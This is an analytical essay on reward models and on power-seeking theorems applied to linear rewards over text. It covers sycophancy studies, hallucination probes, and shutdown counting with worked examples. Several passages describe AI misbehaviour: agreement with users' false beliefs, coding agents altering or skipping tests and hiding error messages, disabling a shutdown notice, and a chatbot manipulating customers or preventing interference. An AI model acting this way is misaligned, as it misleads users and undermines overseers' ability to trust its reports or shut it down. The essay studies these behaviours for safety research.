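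These results are good evidence for a moderate version of the text view. Wording affects the score even when the answer stays the same, and pressure against one property of the text can change another. But the effects on truth count against the strongest version, in which reward models respond only to wording.

### Agreement with the user

Evidence for approval features comes mainly from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. On simple factual questions, such as who wrote *Huckleberry Finn* or how many planets there are, the 2024 reward model gave much higher scores to responses that told the user they were right and apologised for a mistake. Removing three features associated with phrases such as "I stand corrected" and "You're right" reduced this bonus but did not eliminate it.

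People's choices show a similar tendency. Sharma and colleagues (2023) labelled features of the responses in a preference dataset, including whether they were truthful and whether they matched the user's beliefs, and used logistic regression to predict which response people had chosen. This amounts to fitting a linear reward to people's choices, using labelled features instead of a network's hidden states. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that in this analysis, people were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

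Shapira and colleagues looked for the same preference in three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They used prompts containing a false belief, such as a question about whether muscle can turn into fat followed by "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. For each of the three models, the agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

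Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so the reward models didn't simply reward agreement. But the comparison doesn't fully separate agreement from style. The researchers produced the two kinds of response by telling the model either to support the user or to be accurate. They acknowledge that the agreeing responses may have sounded more encouraging or assertive, and they didn't control for length.

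The reward gap predicted how optimisation changed the responses. The researchers had a language model generate several responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more responses made the selected one more likely to agree with the false belief on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less likely on the others. They had measured the reward gaps on responses from a different language model, so the gaps weren't specific to one set of texts.

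Under the formula for the best policy, a modest gap in reward can change behavior a lot. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 1 point more than every correction. If the penalty strength β is 1, the best policy agrees 40% of the time. If β is 0.1, it agrees more than 99.9% of the time. If the model never agreed with the false belief to begin with, the best policy would never agree with it either.

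Shapira and colleagues also work out which human preferences produce such a gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average score difference between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that labellers prefer agreement. This average can favour corrections even when labellers choose agreement more often. Suppose labellers prefer agreement to a correction 60% of the time for nine out of ten agreeing responses, but only 1% of the time for the tenth. The log-odds are about 0.41 for the first group and −4.60 for the second, which average to −0.09, so corrections get a slightly higher average reward.

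A reward model that favours agreement may only be comparing the response with the opinion in the prompt, which is closer to a property of the text than a prediction of what an evaluator thinks. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why labellers might favour agreement. They may find it kinder or more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. The researchers conjecture that, if shared misconceptions matter, people who label responses to their own prompts should produce more sycophantic reward models than people who label responses to somebody else's. This would be a useful test of the approval view because the text could stay the same while the evaluator's beliefs changed.

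Agreement and length may also be hard to separate. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that classifiers trained on a reward model's hidden states to recognise either sycophancy or excessive length were also fairly good at recognising the other, which suggests that the two overlap in those hidden states. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore also favour agreement, although it had no measurable effect on sycophancy in their training experiment.

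### When the user's opinion conflicts with the facts

Fein and colleagues ran the most informative comparison of truth and agreement with the user. They selected questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and measured how often the model scored that answer highest.

| Reward model | User is wrong | User is right | Difference |
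|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 72.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 58.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 40.9 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | −3.1 |

The first column shows how the user's opinion affects the rankings. Without the suggestion, the reward models had ranked the correct answer first on all of these questions. A wrong suggestion moved the correct answer out of first place in at least 24% of cases, and in 58% for one of the better models on standard benchmarks.

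The last column shows the influence of correctness. It would be zero for a reward model that responded only to agreement, because the model would favor the user's answer equally often whether the user was right or wrong. The difference was more than 40 percentage points in all four newer models, but the DeBERTa model favored the user's answer about 60% of the time in both cases. It had got all of these questions right without a suggestion, so its original answers may have been partly luck, or any suggestion may have disturbed its scores.

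This is close to the mixed column of the crossed test, in which truth and belief both have positive weights. The balance between them varies greatly between models, even those from the same developer. In Nadaf's small test, Skywork and ArmoRM both strongly penalised sycophancy, but the test used only two pairs of responses for each model, too few to show how often the models side with users who are wrong.

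Fein and colleagues found the bias toward agreeing with the user harder to remove than length or hedging biases. They tried subtracting a single direction for agreement, but reducing agreement with wrong users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. This suggests that the agreement direction overlaps with useful information in the hidden states. Another set of weights might still separate them, since the researchers tested only one way of finding the direction. If no weights could, a developer would have to change the backbone.

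Like RM-Bench, this experiment can't distinguish the truth from what a well-informed evaluator would believe. Fein and colleagues also note that their study is mostly limited to tasks with verifiable answers. The study therefore gives little indication of how these models would score an agent's account of its own actions when nobody can easily check what happened.

### Features related to truth and harm

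Sparse autoencoders offer another way to look for features related to facts. In SparseRM, Liu and colleagues examined the ten features most useful for predicting preferences on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions about common misconceptions. Four of these features concern whether statements are correct, according to their published descriptions, including one that responds to "WRONG, untrue remarks" and another that responds to negation or disagreement. In SARM, Zhang and colleagues similarly report that some features associated with preferred responses reflect factual accuracy.

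These labels are weaker evidence than they may seem. A feature that responds to remarks about falsehood may be active when a text calls a claim false, even if the claim is true. Truthful answers on TruthfulQA often have to contradict a popular belief, so a feature for disagreement could predict the right answer without tracking the facts. Testing this would require texts that wrongly deny a true statement as well as texts that rightly deny a false one.

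Other features respond to what a text is about, whether or not its claims are true. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two small Llama reward models on about 102,000 safety-focused comparisons, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the hidden states three-quarters of the way through the network. They ranked the features by how much their activity differed between preferred and rejected responses. The top feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory material.

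GPT-4o rated each of the 100 highest-ranked features for relevance to safety, on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of these ratings were close to 5, while ratings for 100 randomly chosen features varied much more. In a separate check on 500 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time.

A reward model with such features represents much more than length and tone. But recognising that a response contains abuse is different from knowing whether its claims are true, so these features don't support the world view. Shi and colleagues also selected the features by their association with preferences. Unlike the 2024 researchers, who removed features and measured the change in score, they didn't show in this analysis how much each feature affects the reward.

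### Factual accuracy as a reward

The strongest case for world-state features comes from Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, whose system reduced hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT by 58%. Its reward came from probes on the hidden states of the original model, which stayed frozen while the policy changed. The policy could therefore earn more reward only by writing different text, not by changing the features the probes read.

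This is close to the fixed feature map that theorists assume, but the probes aren't linear readouts of one hidden state. They use attention, which lets them combine information from many tokens. A simple probe of this kind computes

a₁(v·h₁) + a₂(v·h₂) + …

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the hidden states at different tokens, v is a fixed direction, and the weights a₁, a₂ and so on themselves depend on the hidden states. The same direction can thus count heavily at the name of a person and hardly at all at a comma. The full reward also multiplied the probe's output by ratings for legibility and relevance, so it wasn't a weighted sum of the three.

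Only 10 percentage points of the reduction came from the policy making fewer false claims. The system achieved a 31% reduction without inserting corrections as the model wrote, and the original, untrained model did about as well with monitoring and inserted corrections. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the probes to find errors rather than as a reward.

When the trained policy placed corrections in its text, the probes caught only 56% of all hallucinations, and 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations. The system corrected 22% of the hallucinations that the probes caught, retracted another 36%, and failed to deal properly with the remaining 42%.

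The policy doesn't seem to have earned its reward through obvious changes in style. Without the live corrections, its long answers contained an average of 63.4 factual claims, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it hadn't learned to make fewer claims. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers from the two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time. These results count against the probes having mainly detected length or polish.

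Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with Gemma's written judgements. They generated 256 possible corrections for each hallucination and used either the probes or Gemma's ratings, from 1 to 10, to choose one. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The researchers conclude that Gemma's hidden states contain a better ranking of the corrections than it can express in writing. That may be right, but the probes had an advantage because they, unlike Gemma, were trained on labelled examples of good and bad corrections.

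Those labels came from Gemini with web search, and the researchers used much the same grading system to measure the final reduction in hallucinations. They checked the grading by hand, but any consistent mistake by Gemini would affect both the reward and the final measurement. The main advantage of the probes was their lower cost, about $3,800 to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every correction. Showing that the probes track the facts rather than Gemini's judgments would require claims on which web search leads Gemini to the wrong answer, and a more reliable source to identify those claims.

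## What counts as an outcome when the reward is read from a transcript

In the Pac-Man example, rewards went to events in the game, such as eating the cherry or dying. A reward model scores transcripts instead. If a system accepts shutdown in a transcript, the reward model receives only the sentence in which it accepts, not the shutdown itself. So we have to decide what the outcomes are before we can count how many reward functions favour shutdown.

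### Text generation as a decision problem

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action only adds one token to the end of the text. The reward is zero for every action except the stop token, which receives the score of the complete response. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same description but also ends the episode when the text reaches a maximum length.

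We can instead treat the whole response as a single action, which *From r to Q* (2024) contrasts with treating each token as an action. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) likewise describes traditional preference training as a problem with only one step. The model picks one response from all possible responses and makes no later choices, so it has no options to keep open. Power-seeking theorems could apply to the token-by-token version because the model makes later choices there.

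In the token-by-token version, the state contains a complete record of the model's actions, so two different sequences of tokens never lead to the same state. In most games, by contrast, many sequences of moves lead to the same position.

### A language with two words

Suppose a model's vocabulary has two words, A and B, and a stop token, and the model can write at most three words. It has 15 possible outputs.

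| First choice | Complete outputs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | (empty) | 1 |
| A | A, AA, AB, AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB | 7 |
| B | B, BA, BB, BAA, BAB, BBA, BBB | 7 |

If we assign 15 different rewards to these outputs in every possible order, each output has the highest reward in 1/15 of the orders. So stopping at once is best in 1/15 of them, starting with A in 7/15, and starting with B in 7/15. This agrees with a scaling law that Turner proposed in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. Roughly, if one choice leaves n times as many options as another, at least n/(n + 1) of the permuted versions of any reward function favour the choice with more options. Here n is 14, because continuing leaves 14 possible outputs and stopping leaves one.

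A and B tie because of a symmetry. Each output in the second row pairs with the output in the third row that differs only in starting with B instead of A. If we swap the rewards within each pair, a reward function that made A the best start now makes B the best start, and vice versa. This doesn't depend on what the words mean, so A and B would still tie under unrestricted rewards if A meant "I accept shutdown" and B meant "I refuse".

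Randomly permuted rewards do disfavour stopping, but a stop token only ends a response, and the system can go on to answer the next prompt. These rewards tend to favour long responses, because most possible outputs are as long as the limit allows. In the example, eight of the 15 outputs use all three words. With GPT-2's vocabulary, more than 99.99% of all texts of up to a hundred tokens are exactly a hundred tokens long, so the best response under a randomly permuted reward would nearly always run to the limit. Trained reward models don't behave this way. Several of the newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested even chose correct solutions less often when those solutions were long.

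The count also assumes that the policy picks the highest-scoring output. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model breaks the symmetry between A and B. Suppose the starting model begins with A 99 times as often as with B, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. When the penalty strength β is 1, rewards can change these odds by a factor of at most 2.7, so A remains at least 36 times as likely as B under every permutation. When β is 0.1, some permutations can reverse the preference.

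A tendency to accept or refuse real shutdown can appear once something in the world depends on the text. Suppose a computer switches off if the output is empty or begins with A, and does a different task for each of the seven outputs that begin with B. If the reward depends only on what the computer does, there are eight outcomes instead of 15, and refusing shutdown is best in 7/8 of the permutations.

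Now suppose an operator carries out the system's parting instructions if it accepts shutdown, but switches it off and ignores everything it wrote if it refuses or says nothing. If each of the seven acceptances leads to a different result, 7/8 of the permutations favour accepting. Only the map from the 15 texts to events has changed. A learned reward model can have such a tendency only if its features group texts by what they would bring about, which features for length or politeness do not do.

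### Rewards for actions and rewards for observations

In August 2021 Turner published a more general result about what an objective can depend on. In one of his examples, an agent looks at a picture of black and white pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on the first step, it "dies", and its later choices no longer affect the picture. The table compares this with flipping the second pixel first, for a picture of four pixels.

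| The reward can depend on | Histories after dying | Histories after surviving | Permuted rewards that favour surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and images | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | As many as favour dying |
| Images only | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | All but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Final image only | 1 | 16 | At least 16 in 17 |

(The 16 in the last row is Turner's count of all possible four-pixel pictures. Strictly, a fixed number of flips determines whether the number of black pixels is odd or even, so only 8 can appear at the end and the share is 8 in 9.)

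Instrumental convergence is the tendency of many objectives to favour the same means, such as survival. It disappears in the first row because the dead agent's useless choices are still part of its history. Each of its histories can be matched with one of the survivor's, and swapping their values turns an objective that favours dying into one that favours surviving. If the objective can't depend on actions, all the dead agent's histories become identical and this swap is no longer possible. Narrowing the class of objectives can therefore strengthen the tendency, because it removes the objectives that had balanced those favouring survival.

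An old experiment with chess software shows the counting effect. Programmers had an engine assign random values to positions and play against itself at different search depths. The version that searched deeper consistently won. The highest random value is more likely to lie on a branch with many positions, so the deeper search tended to choose moves that gave its pieces more mobility. Text generation differs from chess because any word leaves the same vocabulary available for the next one, whereas chess moves vary in how many further moves they allow.

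A response to a single prompt is almost entirely an action history, because the model writes every token after the prompt and the environment adds nothing. The model also reads back what it has written, so the text could also be called an observation history, but Turner points out that the two are equivalent if each observation includes the previous action. Unrestricted rewards over responses therefore belong in the first row of the table, where there is no tendency to seek power.

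The stop token seems to be an exception only because it ends the record. Suppose the model keeps choosing among its three tokens after a stop, with no effect, and we always record three choices. There are then 27 records, nine for each first token, so stopping is as likely to be the best first choice as either A or B. The 14/15 in the earlier count therefore depends on whether we record choices that have no effect.

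### A chatbot and its customer

Critics have argued that such counts depend on arbitrary modelling choices. One critic imagined a student who writes down every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, different actions always lead to different states, and every non-terminal state has the same power. Turner replied in *MDPs are not subjective* that the states depend on the dynamics of the task and on how a system actually encodes its inputs and actions, so Pac-Man's death counts as a huge number of different states only if the encoding distinguishes them.

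The critic then proposed a chatbot that works as a salesperson. An episode is one exchange with a customer, and the state is all the text so far. If that text includes messages sent after the customer has closed the browser window, power is again the same everywhere. Turner agreed, and concluded that most goals in this environment favour no particular behaviour. The critic objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot might still manipulate the customer or hack their computer, take control of resources, and stop anyone from interfering.

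Turner answered that the critic had switched to a different problem. In the text version, the chatbot fills each slot in turn with a string, and nothing the customer does limits what it can write next. Describing a world around these strings doesn't change the chatbot's options, so it can't make most rewards favour takeover.

The critic considered a reward equal to the amount of money the customer pays, and a state that gives the location of every atom. If some string would secure enormous payments and prevent interference, the best policy must use it or do at least as well some other way. Turner replied that this is true of any string and any reward it serves, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most rewards. The critic thought we should instead weight rewards by how likely we are to meet a system that pursues them, which favours simple rewards. Otherwise, adding a log of actions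 to any environment would eliminate instrumental convergence, even if the log affected nothing.

Turner accepted that consequence for rewards spread evenly over all the states of the logged environment. But ordinary rewards don't depend on the log, so adding it doesn't change whatever tendency they had. So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both expect convergence for many structured rewards about the world, and the critic never claimed it for arbitrary rewards over text.

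Turner is right about the unrestricted class, but as the critic says, that class is a poor guide to the rewards people would give a sales chatbot. Which argument applies to a real chatbot depends on where the reward comes from. If the company trains it on recorded payments, a message that gets the customer to pay earns a high reward, whatever means it uses. If a reward model scores the message as soon as the chatbot has written it, the customer's response cannot affect the reward. The reward model might have a feature that predicts sales, but the chatbot would then be optimising the prediction, including its mistakes.

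Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related objection to the theorems. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rewards favour entering it. Anyone who accepts this conclusion could easily make agents safe by teaching them about Dreamland. One could reply that an agent would value all these states about equally, but then the argument for power-seeking can no longer rely on counting states.

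Turner's point about encodings doesn't fully answer this, because developers could build a Dreamland, and text already contains one. In the two-word language, the seven outputs that begin by accepting shutdown are a small Dreamland, and a real vocabulary allows a vast number of harmless continuations after a sentence that accepts shutdown. For reward models, the second reply seems right, since many of these continuations would have similar features and similar scores. But we would then be counting feature values instead of texts, and the result would depend on which features the reward model has.

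### Agents with tools

The transcript of an agent with tools also contains text that the agent didn't write. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) describes coding agents whose state is the prompt plus all tool calls so far and their outputs. The agents can run commands, read and edit files, or finish. The final reward is 1 if the code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. When an agent finishes early, the formal description fills the remaining steps with empty actions and observations, so stopping still leads to only one history.

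Suppose a coding agent has three turns. On the first, it either complies with a shutdown notice or disables it. On each later turn, it issues one of two commands. If it disabled the notice, the two commands return different outputs. If it complied, neither command runs, and both return "session closed".

Four pairs of commands are possible whether the agent complies or disables the notice, so unrestricted rewards over whole transcripts favour neither choice. If the reward depends only on what the commands return, there is one outcome after complying and four after disabling the notice. Disabling it is then best in 4/5 of the permutations. Tools therefore make the second row of Turner's table relevant to language models, provided that the reward depends only on the observations and not on the agent's own words and commands.

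A reward based on tests depends on the final code, however the agent describes its work. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model that reads the agent's whole transcript, including the tool outputs. The model is asked whether the agent solved the problem, and the score is its probability of answering yes rather than no. The training labels came from running tests. Adding this score to test-based rewards in reinforcement learning led the trained agent to solve 3 percentage points more of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software tasks.

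But the 4/5 figure assumes that any sequence of outputs could have the highest reward, and developers don't train agents to produce arbitrary logs. If the only reward is for passing the tests, there are no permutations of rewards to count. An agent trained this way may still have a reason to avoid interruption, but only because its particular task usually requires it to keep running until it has fixed the bug.

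Counting transcripts also differs from counting choices when the environment is random. Suppose an agent can finish now, or run an unreliable test that passes half the time. Finishing leads to one transcript and testing to two, but the agent can't choose between those two. If we assign rewards of 10, 9 and 0 to the three transcripts in every order, finishing has the higher expected reward in two-thirds of the orders. With 10, 1 and 0, the share is one-third. The additional transcript therefore creates no general tendency to favor testing. Turner's argument requires a permutation that turns the probabilities available after one choice into some of those available after the other, and no such permutation exists here.

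The agent can also influence what it observes. *ProgAgent* (2026) divides the state into an environment, which includes files and databases, and an interaction history, which contains the task instructions, the agent's actions and reasoning, and what the tools return. Tool calls can change the environment. The paper compares two designs. In the first, the raw output of every tool call goes into the transcript. In the second, the agent writes a program that calls the tools and prints selected results, so the agent partly decides which observations a reward model can later read.

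Some agents interfere with the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists methods such as weakening the tests' conditions, marking tests to be skipped and changing the expected outputs. A log that shows success after such a change is an observation, but the agent has partly produced it.

Lang and colleagues study evaluators who judge a policy only by what they observe. They prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, and the policy that is best under the learned reward is worse than the truly best policy, then the learned policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, it makes evaluators overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would, for example by hiding error messages. In overjustification, it accepts worse results so that evaluators underestimate them less, for example by filling the log with unnecessary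 detail.

An agent can hide an error or alter a test without resisting shutdown, but only while it can still write to the relevant files. A reward based on the log can therefore make write access valuable, even if access itself earns no reward. If the reward model's input also includes a record of which tests the agent changed, and the model subtracts enough for those changes, altering the tests no longer increases the total reward.

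## What the theorems say when rewards are linear in learned features

After deciding what counts as an outcome, we still have to choose which reward functions to count. The original theorems permute the rewards of outcomes. In a linear reward class, this nearly always produces functions outside the class. We can instead permute the feature weights, which always produces functions in the class, but the result then depends on which features shutdown has.

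### Why a linear class is almost never closed

Suppose there are N outcomes and d features. A reward function is a list of N numbers, and the linear reward class contains every list of the form

R_i = w·φ_i + b

where φ_i is the feature vector of outcome i. If we add two of these functions, subtract one from the other or multiply one by a number, we get another function in the class.

Suppose the class is closed under permutation and contains a function R that gives outcomes i and j different rewards. Swapping those two rewards gives another member, R′, so the difference R − R′ is also in the class. Dividing this difference by R_i − R_j gives a function that is 1 at i, −1 at j and 0 elsewhere, written e_i − e_j. In the Pac-Man example, swapping the first two rewards in (10, 5, 0) gives (5, 10, 0). The difference is (5, −5, 0), and dividing by 5 gives (1, −1, 0).

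Permuting e_i − e_j lets us put the 1 and the −1 on any two outcomes. From these functions we can build every reward function whose values add up to zero:

R = R₁(e₁ − e_N) + R₂(e₂ − e_N) + …

with one term for each outcome except N. The constant b can then raise or lower all the rewards together, so the class must contain every possible reward function over the N outcomes. Specifying an arbitrary reward function takes N independent numbers, but the class has only d + 1 to adjust.

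A linear class can therefore be closed only if N is at most d + 1, or if every reward function in it is constant. With 4,096 weights and a constant, a non-constant class over 4,098 or more outcomes cannot be closed. SARM, the reward model built on a sparse autoencoder, has 65,536 features, which raises that threshold only to 65,538. There are about 10^470 texts of a hundred tokens, far more than either threshold.

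We can't avoid the problem by keeping only part of the class, such as the reward functions with positive weights. If that part were closed under permutation, the set of all weighted sums of its members would be too. That set would still lie inside the linear class, so the same proof would apply. Once there are more than d + 1 outcomes, every non-constant reward function in the class has at least one permuted version outside it.

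Closure under permutation can also fail with only three outcomes. If the first two have the same features and the third has different ones, every reward function in the class gives the first two equal rewards. Swapping the rewards of the second and third outcomes can make the first two unequal, so the resulting reward function is outside the class.

The proof assumes that the features are fixed, so it doesn't cover training that also changes the backbone.

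### The permutations the proof needs

The power-seeking result can still hold for a class of reward functions that isn't closed under permutation. Turner showed in 2022 that it is enough for the class to contain the survival-favouring functions we get by permuting its shutdown-favouring ones. Functions that already favour survival can leave the class when permuted without affecting the result.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem has two conditions. First, for every member of the class that favours shutdown, there must be n permutations that each turn it into a member that favours survival. Second, two different permutations must never turn shutdown-favouring members into the same function, since we would then count that function twice. If both conditions hold, the members of each orbit that favour survival outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to one.

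For the earlier Pac-Man designer who gives points only for fruit, the condition holds automatically because no reward function in the class favours death. For the one who only subtracts points for energy, it fails because no function in the class favours survival. Turner noted that, in general, adding plausible objectives that favour survival makes the condition easier to meet, and adding ones that favour shutdown makes it harder.

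A linear class can partly satisfy the condition. The single-feature class from the Pac-Man example contains (10, 5, 0), which favours death, and (0, 5, 10), which swaps the rewards of death and the apple. It doesn't contain (5, 10, 0), which swaps the rewards of death and the cherry. With only one of the two swaps available, the guaranteed share of reward functions that favour survival falls from two-thirds to one-half.

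With a real reward model, even one such swap is unlikely to stay inside the class. If texts i and j have different rewards, swapping them stays inside the class only if the class contains e_i − e_j. That requires weights that give text i a score of 1, text j a score of −1 and every other possible text a score of exactly 0.

### Permuting the weights instead

Permuting the entries of a weight vector always gives another weight vector, however many outcomes there are. We can therefore apply the theorem to the weights and compare the feature vectors that each choice makes available. If the feature vectors available after going left are, once the features are relabelled, all available after going right, then in every orbit at least as many weight vectors favour right as favour left.

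Turner illustrated this with a small grid. An agent that goes left can settle on a triangle or a plain tile, while one that goes right can settle on a circle, a star or a plain tile. When every tile can have its own reward, the theorem guarantees only that at least half of the permuted rewards favour going right, because the three tiles on the right contain just one complete copy of the two-tile set on the left.

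Suppose instead that the reward depends only on the shape under the agent, with one weight for each shape. There are six ways to assign the weights 3, 2 and 1 to the triangle, circle and star. The triangle is best in two, and the circle or the star is best in the other four, so two-thirds favour going right. If all three weights are negative, the plain tiles are best and the agent is indifferent between left and right. Restricting the rewards in this way raises the guarantee from one-half to two-thirds.

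Features can also weaken the argument for power-seeking. Suppose the reward has one weight for being dead and another for being alive. Swapping the two weights turns any reward that favours survival into one that favours death, so the ratio between the two kinds of reward is one to one. Turner notes that with a separate reward for every state, the ratio could be a thousand to one or stronger in favour of survival.

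Turner also gives a sufficient condition for a symmetry between states to carry over to the features. Swapping two states and then reading off their features must give the same result as reading off the features and then swapping the corresponding labels. Swapping the triangle tile with the circle tile meets this condition because each shape has its own feature. In a reward model, swapping accepting shutdown with refusing it would have to correspond to relabelling the entries of the hidden state, and ordinary training does not ensure that.

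Turner and Tadepalli apply the same reasoning to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of the items it holds at the end of an episode. In the first room it can get only a key, so if it stays there it ends up with a key or nothing.

Suppose the key has a weight of 1 and the other items −1. The best result is then to have just the key, and the agent can stay where it is. If we swap the key's weight with that of the sword, the torch or the amulet, the agent has to leave to get that item. Of the four permutations of these weights, one favours staying and three favour leaving. If all the weights are positive, staying is never best, because an agent that explores can end up with both a key and a sword.

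This argument also depends on how well the agent learns. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, so no choice of item weights can make it seek the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable because they can find more of the available outcomes.

Turner's example from the strategy game *StarCraft II* doesn't require any matching between weight vectors. The reward is a weighted sum of the resources the agent has at the end of the game. If at least one weight is positive, the agent has to survive and gather that resource, however we permute the weights. If all the weights are negative, the agent gets rid of its resources and doesn't mind losing. A commenter objected that an agent with large initial stocks might have to cripple its opponent before it could safely dispose of those stocks. Turner agreed that this could happen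 in some games, but not in standard *StarCraft II*, so the effect of the weights' signs depends on the rules of the game.

### When the features have no symmetry

Turner's other grids use the agent's coordinates as features. In one, the agent can reach (0, 1) by going up or (1, 0) by going right. Swapping the weights on the two coordinates reverses the preference between these positions, so at least half of the weight vectors in each orbit favour going right.

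In another grid, going left makes (−1, 0) and (−1, −1) available, while going right makes (1, 0) and (1, 1) available. The theorem doesn't apply here, even though the two sides look like mirror images, because swapping the coordinates can't turn −1 into 1. If both weights are −1, the agent can get a reward of 2 on the left and at most −1 on the right. Swapping two equal weights changes nothing, so the whole orbit favours left.

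If we draw the direction of the weight vector uniformly at random, left and right are equally likely to be best, because reversing the signs of both weights turns every preference for left into a preference for right, and vice versa. The theorem does not use this symmetry because it counts only permutations of the weights, and a sign reversal is not a permutation.

### A worked example with 101 outcomes

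Suppose an agent can shut down or bring about one of 100 other outcomes, and the reward depends on two features. Shutdown has the features (0, 0). The other outcomes lie elsewhere in the unit square, including at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

Shutdown is best only if both weights are negative, since a positive weight on either feature would make (1, 0) or (0, 1) better. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change which outcome is best, so only the direction of the weight vector matters. Both weights are negative for 90 of the 360 degrees, so shutdown is best for 25% of directions. If we instead permuted 101 different rewards over the outcomes, shutdown would be best in 1 of every 101 permutations, or about 1%.

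Now we replace the first feature with the sum of the two. Shutdown stays at (0, 0), and the outcomes at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) move to (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). As with the earlier change of coordinates, we can adjust the weights so that every outcome keeps its reward, so the class of linear rewards is the same. But shutdown is now best when w₁ and w₁ + w₂ are both negative, which is true for 135 of the 360 degrees, or 37.5% of weight directions.

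In a third case, the other outcomes include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). For any weights, their products w·φ are w₁, w₂ and −w₁ − w₂, which add up to zero. Unless both weights are zero, at least one of them is positive, and that outcome scores higher than shutdown.

| Features of the other outcomes include | Shutdown is best when | Share of directions |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | w₁ < 0 and w₂ < 0 | 25% |
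| (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) | w₁ < 0 and w₁ + w₂ < 0 | 37.5% |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) | never | 0% |

The first two rows describe the same reward functions in different coordinates. The share is (180° − θ)/360°, where θ is the angle at shutdown between the two outermost feature vectors. This angle is 90° in the first row and 45° in the second. Stretching and slanting the coordinates can produce any angle between 0° and 180°, and so any share between 0% and 50%.

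An invertible linear change of coordinates can't affect whether shutdown is ever the single best outcome. An outcome can be the single best only if its feature vector is at a corner of the smallest convex shape containing all the feature vectors, and such a change never moves a corner to the inside. Shutdown is at a corner in the first two cases and inside the shape in the third.

The theorem gives no guarantee here because swapping the features leaves shutdown at (0, 0), and no other outcome has those features. If both weights are negative, they are still negative after a swap, so every weight vector in that orbit favours shutdown, while in other orbits none does. In the shape grid and *Montezuma's Revenge*, however, the agent could also reach (0, 0) after choosing the larger set of options, by ending up on a plain tile or empty-handed.

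Shutdown can also be less likely to be best under a linear class than under the unrestricted count. Suppose there are d features between 0 and 1, shutdown has 0 for all of them, and for each feature some outcome has 1 for that feature and 0 for the rest. Shutdown is then best only if all d weights are negative, which is true for 1 in 2^d weight directions. That is 1 in 128 with seven features, compared with 1 in 101 under the unrestricted count, and about one in a million with 20.

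Shutdown again has a 1 in 101 chance of being best if nothing distinguishes its features from those of the other outcomes. For example, if we draw all 101 feature vectors independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be best for any fixed nonzero weights. This is probably the best argument for using the unrestricted count as a starting estimate when we know nothing about the features. But pretraining data includes a lot of text about shutdown, so a pretrained language model's hidden states may well distinguish shutdown from other outcomes systematically.

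### What the preference data can settle

Training doesn't draw weight vectors at random, so we should count only those that fit the preference data. Suppose that in the first case above, the labellers compare some of the outcomes and training reproduces their preferences exactly. The table shows how often shutdown is the best outcome across the weight directions that remain, in the original coordinates and in the transformed ones. It labels outcomes by their original features.

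| What labellers prefer | Original coordinates | Transformed coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| No comparisons | 25% | 37.5% |
| Shutdown to (1, 1) | 50% | 75% |
| Shutdown to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 0) to shutdown | 0% | 0% |

The comparison in the second row requires w₁ + w₂ to be negative in the original coordinates. This leaves a 180-degree range of weight directions, and both weights are negative in half of it. This constraint raises the share in both columns, but the two shares still differ. The shares match in the last two rows because the comparisons there leave only weight vectors for which the answer about shutdown is the same.

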